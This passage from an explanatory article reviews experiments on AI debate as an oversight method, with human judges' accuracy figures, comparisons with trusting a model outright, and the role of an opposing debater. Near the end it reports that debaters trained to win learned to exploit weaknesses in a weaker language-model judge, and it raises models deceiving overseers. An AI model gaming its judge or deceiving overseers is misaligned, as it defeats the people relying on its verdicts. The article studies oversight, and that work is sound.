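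The 16-point improvement is probably an overestimate. Another 232 people read the same kind of debate before discussing it in groups. Before the discussion, their accuracy had risen by 11 points in one condition and four in the other. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. The discussions added almost nothing. Combining separate judgements worked better. When the researchers sorted judges into groups of three and took the majority answer, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it.

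### Whether debate beats trusting the model

Always trusting a consultant that is wrong half the time gives the right answer only half the time, so people can easily do better. Real models are usually right much more often than that. In Recchia's first study, people were right about 82% of the time when the chatbot was right and 38% when it was wrong. The table shows how they would do with more or less accurate chatbots if those rates stayed the same.

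| How often the chatbot is right | People who question it | People who accept every answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 71% | 75% |
| 90% | 78% | 90% |

The same questioning seems to help with the first chatbot and do harm with the last. Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend comparing debate with "open consultancy", in which the model argues for the answer it would actually give. They knew of no published experiment in which human judges using debate or a similar method had done better than judges using open consultancy with a leading model.

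Carro's experiment did not compare debate with asking a model and accepting its answer, but its results suggest that debate would have done worse. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the language models that also served as judges, chose the right statement 93% of the time before reading any debate, so someone who accepted its answers would have done far better than the human judges. Debate could still be worthwhile if the overseer has reason to think that a model might deceive her, because accepting all its answers would then offer no protection. The benefit would be catching the occasional dangerous falsehood, which average accuracy hardly measures.

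### What an opponent adds

Like the defence lawyer in Berman's mock trials, an opponent can point out contradictions that an overseer might have missed. It can also supply facts that the other side left out, such as the total population missing from Theta's consistent but wrong explanation about Brazil.

But an opponent can also attack a right answer, and the case for a right answer may have flaws of its own. One of Carro's debates was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States had banned them, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that it had only funded research and then lost interest. The debater for the true statement cited Concorde, which showed that such aircraft existed. But the same debater said that Concorde's commercial service began in 1976 and that a ban in 1973 had constrained a functioning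 market, so a judge looking for inconsistencies could have found one in the case for the true statement.

Reading two opposing arguments may make people more sceptical without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. After the conversations in Recchia's first study, the odds people gave the chatbot's own answer rose about fivefold if they had not read opposing arguments, and about threefold if they had. The arguments' effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Jain's raters also showed no detectable benefit from paired arguments.

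In Recchia's study, the two arguments did not respond to each other. Carro's debaters could see what their opponent had said in earlier rounds, and their judges corrected far more errors than they introduced. The replies may have helped by exposing flaws, while a second argument without replies may only have given people another fluent case to consider. The experiments differed in too many other ways to tell. A direct test would give some judges the whole debate and others only the opening statements, then ask both groups which claims conflicted.

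Even a good opponent can't point out an error it can't detect. Both of Carro's debaters were copies of one model, so any misconception it had learned would have affected both. The copy defending the truth would then have had to argue for a claim the model treated as false, perhaps without having learned the best evidence for it.

Developers could also train debaters to win, which might make them better at finding each other's mistakes. Carro and colleagues cite 2026 research in which such training improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit weaknesses in the judge, a less capable language model. Human judges have weaknesses too. If they favour whichever case sounds more consistent, debaters trained on their verdicts will learn to avoid contradictions, leaving their opponents fewer to point out.
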